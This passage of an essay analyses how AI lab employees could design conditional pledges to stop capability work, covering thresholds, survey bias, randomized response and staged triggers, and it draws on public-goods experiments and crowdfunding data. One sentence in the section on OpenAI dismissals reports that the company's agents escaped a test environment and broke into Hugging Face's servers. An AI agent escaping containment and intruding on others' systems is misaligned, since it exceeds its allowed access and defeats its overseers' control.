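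A threshold that is too low can ruin a later attempt. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 researchers would act in a group of 60, and 620 would act in a group of 600. A pledge with a threshold of 600 would trigger with 20 people to spare. But suppose the organizers first try a threshold of 60, the pledge triggers, and the lab dismisses all 60 signers and replaces them with people who would never sign. Only 560 people willing to act in a group of 600 remain, so the larger pledge fails. Researchers who watched the 60 leave may also require a larger group than before.

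For a pledge meant to slow a lab, a threshold that is too high is the easier mistake to recover from if the names stay secret. The organizers can run a failed pledge again, but they can't get 60 people their jobs back. That is a reason to err on the high side the first time. It no longer applies if the list is likely to leak, because a pledge that has no hope of reaching its threshold then exposes people for as long as it stays open.

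### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees at the start of October 2026. The dispute was not about a pledge, but it shows how little protection a group of three has.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact inside the company, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

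OpenAI first said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it dismissed had handled sensitive information outside company procedures (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

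The researchers give a different account. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job. Wang said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had been given the access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and had reported accidentally opening a sensitive email within minutes of doing so. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

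OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organization Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

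An outsider can't tell which account is right, but either should worry people organizing a pledge, because they would have to talk privately with staff at rival labs. Many would do it over Signal with disappearing messages. Balesni had been negotiating between companies about keeping AI models' reasoning readable to human monitors. According to the letter, he had the support of senior people, which pledge organizers would not have.

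Korbak said that the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Korbak and others wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals raised the exposure cost (e) for people not involved in the dispute, even if OpenAI had good reasons for them.

By contrast, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the letter. Signing was safe mainly because the company had endorsed it, but OpenAI would also have struggled to dismiss 394 people at once. The groups that AI companies have dismissed were much smaller. OpenAI removed two researchers in 2024, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, and Google dismissed 50 protesters that year. No AI company appears to have dismissed several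 hundred protesters at once, although few have had an occasion to. A threshold of 50 at a lab is therefore no higher than the number of protesters Google has already dismissed.

On 29 October, four weeks too late for Korbak, Wang and Balesni, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. A company thinking of dismissing 50 signers might take such attention into account.

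### Groups that can talk

Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on small versions of this problem, usually with students and a few dollars. In *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983) put people in groups of seven and gave each person $5. If enough of them gave up their $5 (three in some groups, five in others), everyone in the group got $10, including those who had kept their money.

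Groups that could talk beforehand named exactly as many contributors as they needed. They always got the bonus, and almost none had more contributors than necessary. Groups that could not talk did much worse.

Naming people works because it removes both of a contributor's worries. If a group that needs three people names three, each knows that the bonus depends on her, so she can't leave it to someone else, and she knows which two others to watch. In the payoff formula, q and Q become equal, as they do when a contract needs everybody, but only among the three people named.

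A team of 15 who train a lab's models could meet, agree that 12 of them would be enough, and choose which 12. Six hundred people at four companies can't hold such a meeting. The 12 contributors would also know one another's names, so any one of them could expose the rest. Naming contributors therefore suits a narrow pool of people who already trust one another.

### What raises the success rate

Most threshold experiments do not allow talking, and they succeed much less often. The usual success rate is around 40% to 60%, even though the groups would be better off succeeding. Croson and Marks (2000), in *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, combined earlier experiments and ran a new one to see how much the size of the prize matters. Their measure is the step return:

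step return = total benefit to the group ÷ total contribution required

In the groups of seven, the bonus was worth $70 altogether. It cost $15 when three people had to contribute and $25 when five had to, so the step return (the total bonus divided by its cost) was 4.7 with the lower threshold and 2.8 with the higher one. Croson and Marks found that people contribute more when the step return is higher.

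A pledge's cost is the threshold multiplied by what each signer gives up. If 150 signers each lose $100,000, the stoppage costs them $15 million, and with 600 signers it costs $60 million. The step return would fall by three quarters if the larger stoppage did no more good than the smaller one, and would stay the same if it did four times as much. A drafter should therefore raise the threshold only as long as extra signers slow the lab more or make dismissals harder.

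### Not knowing how many are needed

In those experiments everyone knew the threshold. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't. Groups of ten players could pay into a common fund to prevent a disaster that would cost them all money. Most groups paid enough when they knew that 150 tokens would prevent it. When they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed and the disaster was almost certain. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did little harm.

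In a 2014 follow-up, they varied the width of the range. Groups often succeeded when the range was narrow, and almost never when it was wide. With a wide range, a player who cuts her contribution raises everybody's risk only slightly, so she is tempted to do it, whereas with a sharp threshold the same cut could cause the disaster.

Theoretical results are more mixed. McBride (2003) describes earlier models in which some extra uncertainty about the threshold often, but not always, raises contributions. The uncertainty can make more people think their contribution might be decisive.

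Lab staff don't know how many absences it would take to slow a lab or move a government. Organizers can't remove that uncertainty, but they can state exactly how many signatures will trigger the pledge. Letting a committee decide when "enough" people had signed would add the kind of uncertainty that Barrett and Dannenberg found harmful. Organizers are better off committing to a number they are unsure of than leaving it open.

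### Crowdfunding campaigns

Crowdfunding projects use thresholds with real money and involve far more people than laboratory experiments do. Ethan Mollick's *The dynamics of crowdfunding* (2014) studied about 48,500 Kickstarter projects, of which just under half reached their target. The failed projects raised about 10% of their target on average, and only 3% of them reached half of it. A quarter of the funded projects finished no more than 3% over their target, and about half finished no more than 10% over.

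If pledges follow the Kickstarter pattern, one with a threshold of 400 would typically have about 40 signatures if it failed and perhaps 410 or 440 if it succeeded. The second figure matters more to a drafter, who might set a threshold of 100 in the hope that 400 people will join once it looks safe. The Kickstarter record suggests that they often won't. A pledge that needs 400 people to leave the lab should probably set its threshold at 400.

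The comparison with crowdfunding has limits. A project creator who is slightly short can ask relatives for the money, and creators sometimes narrowly reach their goal by paying the last part themselves. An organizer can't make up for missing researchers in either way. Backers also get a product, so they have less reason than strikers to care how many others have joined.

Crosetto and Regner (2018), in *It's never too late*, followed individual pledges on the German crowdfunding platform Startnext and found that most projects that eventually succeeded did not look on track three quarters of the way through. An employee pledge with few names after two months of a three-month campaign may likewise still reach its threshold, particularly if staff are waiting for others to sign first.

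### From letter signers to an estimate

A drafter with no survey can start with the signers of an earlier letter, such as July's *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,116 signers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta on its first day. The drafter can then guess what fraction of them would sign and keep a pledge to stop capability work for three months.

The low rate, 0.3%, comes from the Maven protest, which had about 12 resignations from 4,000 signers. The middle rate of 5% and the high rate of 20% are assumptions. Across the four labs, the three rates would give about 3, 56 and 223 people. The table shows which conditions those numbers would meet.

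| Condition | Conversion needed | At 0.3% | At 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 at each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 79% | fails | fails | fails |
| 500 in total | 45% | fails | fails | fails |
| 200 in total | 18% | fails | fails | triggers |
| 30 at each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 16% | fails | fails | triggers |
| 50 in total | 4.5% | fails | triggers | triggers |
| 3 in total | 0.3% | triggers | triggers | triggers |

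The second column is more useful than the others because it doesn't depend on a guess. Anyone who proposes a threshold of 150 signers at each of three labs is assuming that four in five of Google's 191 letter signers would stop work, or that the pledge would attract many people who did not sign the letter. OpenAI's count has since risen by about a fifth, to 394, but the condition is hardest to meet at Google.

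Even the high rate implies only about 107 people at Anthropic, or 2% of the staff. On this estimate, a pledge could only reach thresholds well below those that would obviously slow a lab, and setting a different threshold wouldn't change that. Organizers would have to make people more willing to join or ask for a smaller commitment, such as a week's leave.

The estimate may be too low. The dozen people who left over Maven resigned permanently, with no promise that thousands of colleagues would join them, so their 0.3% rate measures what people do without a pledge. More people are probably willing to act in a group of 500 than in a group of 12, which is why the F(T) test uses a separate count for each threshold. Applying a single conversion rate to every row of the table ignores this difference, so it probably makes high thresholds look harder to reach than they are.

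Other factors lower the estimate. The 1,116 include people who were agreeing with their employer as much as with the cause, and some who do no capability work. If half of the 223 did no capability work, only about 110 people at four companies would have any to stop.

### Why surveys overstate willingness

A private survey could replace these guesses with answers, but people tend to overstate what they would do in a hypothetical situation. A respondent can say yes without talking to a lawyer or working out how to pay the mortgage, and may say yes because they want the organizers to go ahead in case other people are braver.

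Economists have measured this gap by comparing what some people say they would pay for something with what others actually pay. List and Gallet (2001) reviewed such experiments and found that hypothetical answers overstated real ones by a factor of about three on average. Murphy and colleagues (2005) reviewed a different set of studies and found a smaller median factor of 1.35. Neither review covers anything like losing a job, so the factor for a work stoppage could be higher than both.

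A drafter can still use the range to test thresholds. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a survey asks each of a lab's 1,000 researchers whether they would stop work for three months as part of a group of a given size.

| Threshold | Say they would act | Divided by 1.35 | Divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | 67, triggers | 30, fails |
| 100 | 330 | 244, triggers | 110, triggers |
| 200 | 480 | 356, triggers | 160, fails |
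| 400 | 600 | 444, triggers | 200, fails |

The survey, taken at face value, supports any of the four thresholds. Only the threshold of 100 still works after the heavier discount, so a cautious drafter would choose it if losing 100 researchers would matter to the lab. If it would not, the drafter would have to risk a threshold of 400 or give up on this action.

People who ignore the survey should count as refusals. If 300 of 1,000 researchers reply and half of them say yes, the safe estimate of support is 150, not 500, because people who are keen on a stoppage are the most likely to answer a survey about one.

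### Why fear hides willingness

Fear, by contrast, leads people to understate their willingness to join. A researcher who would join 400 colleagues may still answer no on a stranger's web form, because a truthful yes puts her on a list. This is especially likely if she has just seen OpenAI dismiss three people after reportedly looking through their phones.

Statisticians deal with this through a method called randomized response. Each person privately flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer yes whatever they think, and if it lands tails, they answer truthfully. Nobody can infer much from one person's yes, but the organizers can still work out the total. If a fraction w of the staff is truly willing, the fraction y who answer yes will be

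y = 1/2 + w/2, so **w = 2y − 1**

If 60% say yes, then 20% are willing, so only one in three of those who said yes meant it. A manager who saw the answers would learn fairly little about any one employee.

This method makes the estimate less precise. With 400 replies, the margin of error on that 20% is about 10 percentage points, compared with about 4 if everyone had answered directly and honestly. The survey would also need a separate question, with a new coin flip, for each threshold. The method hides only the answer, so an employer who learned that somebody had received the survey at a private address might still wonder why.

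The two biases don't reliably cancel out, so organizers could treat the figure from a direct survey as uncertain in both directions and run a small randomized version alongside it to see how much people were holding back.

### Letting signers name their own minimum

The organizers can also avoid choosing a number by having each signer write down the smallest group in which they would act. A referee then looks for the largest group that is big enough for all its members.

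To do this, the referee sorts the minimums from lowest to highest. A group of k people is possible if the kth minimum on the list is no larger than k. Suppose ten people sign with these minimums:

3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 8, 8, 9, 12, 12

The fifth minimum is 5, so a group of five meets every member's minimum. The sixth, seventh and eighth are 8, 8 and 9, so groups of six, seven and eight don't, and neither do groups of nine or ten. Five people therefore act. If the person who wrote 9 had written 8, the eighth minimum would be 8 and eight people would act, three more than before. A small change in one rioter's threshold has a similar effect on the size of the riot in Granovetter's example.

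This method finds the threshold that suits the signers without a survey, and their answers are more reliable than survey answers because they are binding. The referee should wait for a deadline before working out who is in the group. Otherwise the first five would leave as soon as they could, and might lose their jobs before the eighth had signed.

Letting signers choose their own thresholds has weaknesses too. Someone can write 900 and appear supportive with almost no risk of having to stop. A company can easily dismiss a group of five, so the organizers would need to set a floor, such as no trigger below 100 people. Secrecy matters even more than usual, because the list would show the employer who was willing to act almost alone. With several labs involved, a signer may also need to state more than one number, such as "at least 100 at my lab and 50 at OpenAI." Finding the largest group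 that satisfies hundreds of such conditions takes a computer, and signers would have to trust the result.

### Staged thresholds

With a single threshold, a drafter has to trade one mistake against the other. Staged thresholds put several in one pledge, each releasing a stronger action. For example:

- At 50 signers, the referee announces the number and keeps the names secret.
- At 200, everyone who has signed takes the same week off.
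- At 600, they all stop capability work for three months.

If the pledge stalls at 250 signers, they still stop work for a week, so they have not risked exposure for nothing. Nobody gives up three months' pay in a group of 60. If three months' pay is $100,000, a week's stoppage costs each signer about $7,700, which far more people could afford.

Kurzban and colleagues (2001) give a reason to expect people to move through the stages together. They note that in many experiments, players who expect others to give more tend to give more themselves, which suggests that people want to match their group and dislike both free riding and being taken advantage of. The evidence that expectations cause giving is weaker, since someone who has decided to give little may assume that others will too. But if people match one another, a shared week off could persuade some of them that the rest are serious.

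The week off also reveals the signers to their managers. Once two hundred people have taken the same week off, the lab has until the next stage to reassign their work, offer bonuses or find grounds to dismiss some of them. A drafter could delay this exposure by keeping the early stages anonymous and going straight from a published count to the full stoppage, but then signers would not see one another act beforehand. Whether a visible early stage is worth the exposure depends on how the lab would react, which its staff can judge better than outsiders.

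### Deadlines and relaunches

If a threshold is too high, a deadline limits how long the pledge puts signers at risk. The risk ends on the closing date if the referee deletes the list that day. If the pledge is open-ended, each month it stays open gives the employer another chance to find the list.

Organizers can also learn from a failed round. If a pledge with a threshold of 400 closes with 330 names, they know that 330 people would sign at that threshold, but they don't know how many would sign at 300. Some of the 330 may have joined only because the group would be large. Before deleting the list, the referee could ask each signer for the smallest number of signers they would accept and publish only the totals. The organizers could then use those totals to choose the next threshold.

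If signers behave like donors, the first weeks of a relaunch matter a great deal. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) asked 3,000 households to give to a university campaign with a fixed goal. Contributions rose nearly sixfold when households were told that 67% of the money was already in place rather than 10%. A promise to return the money if the campaign fell short raised them by only about 20%. A conditional pledge already has the equivalent of the refund. Organizers could add the equivalent of the seed money by quietly collecting signatures through people they trust, and opening the pledge to everyone only once it is halfway to its threshold.

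They could not repeat this many times, because each failure would make the next request less credible. In any case, a three-month pledge could run only about five times before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.
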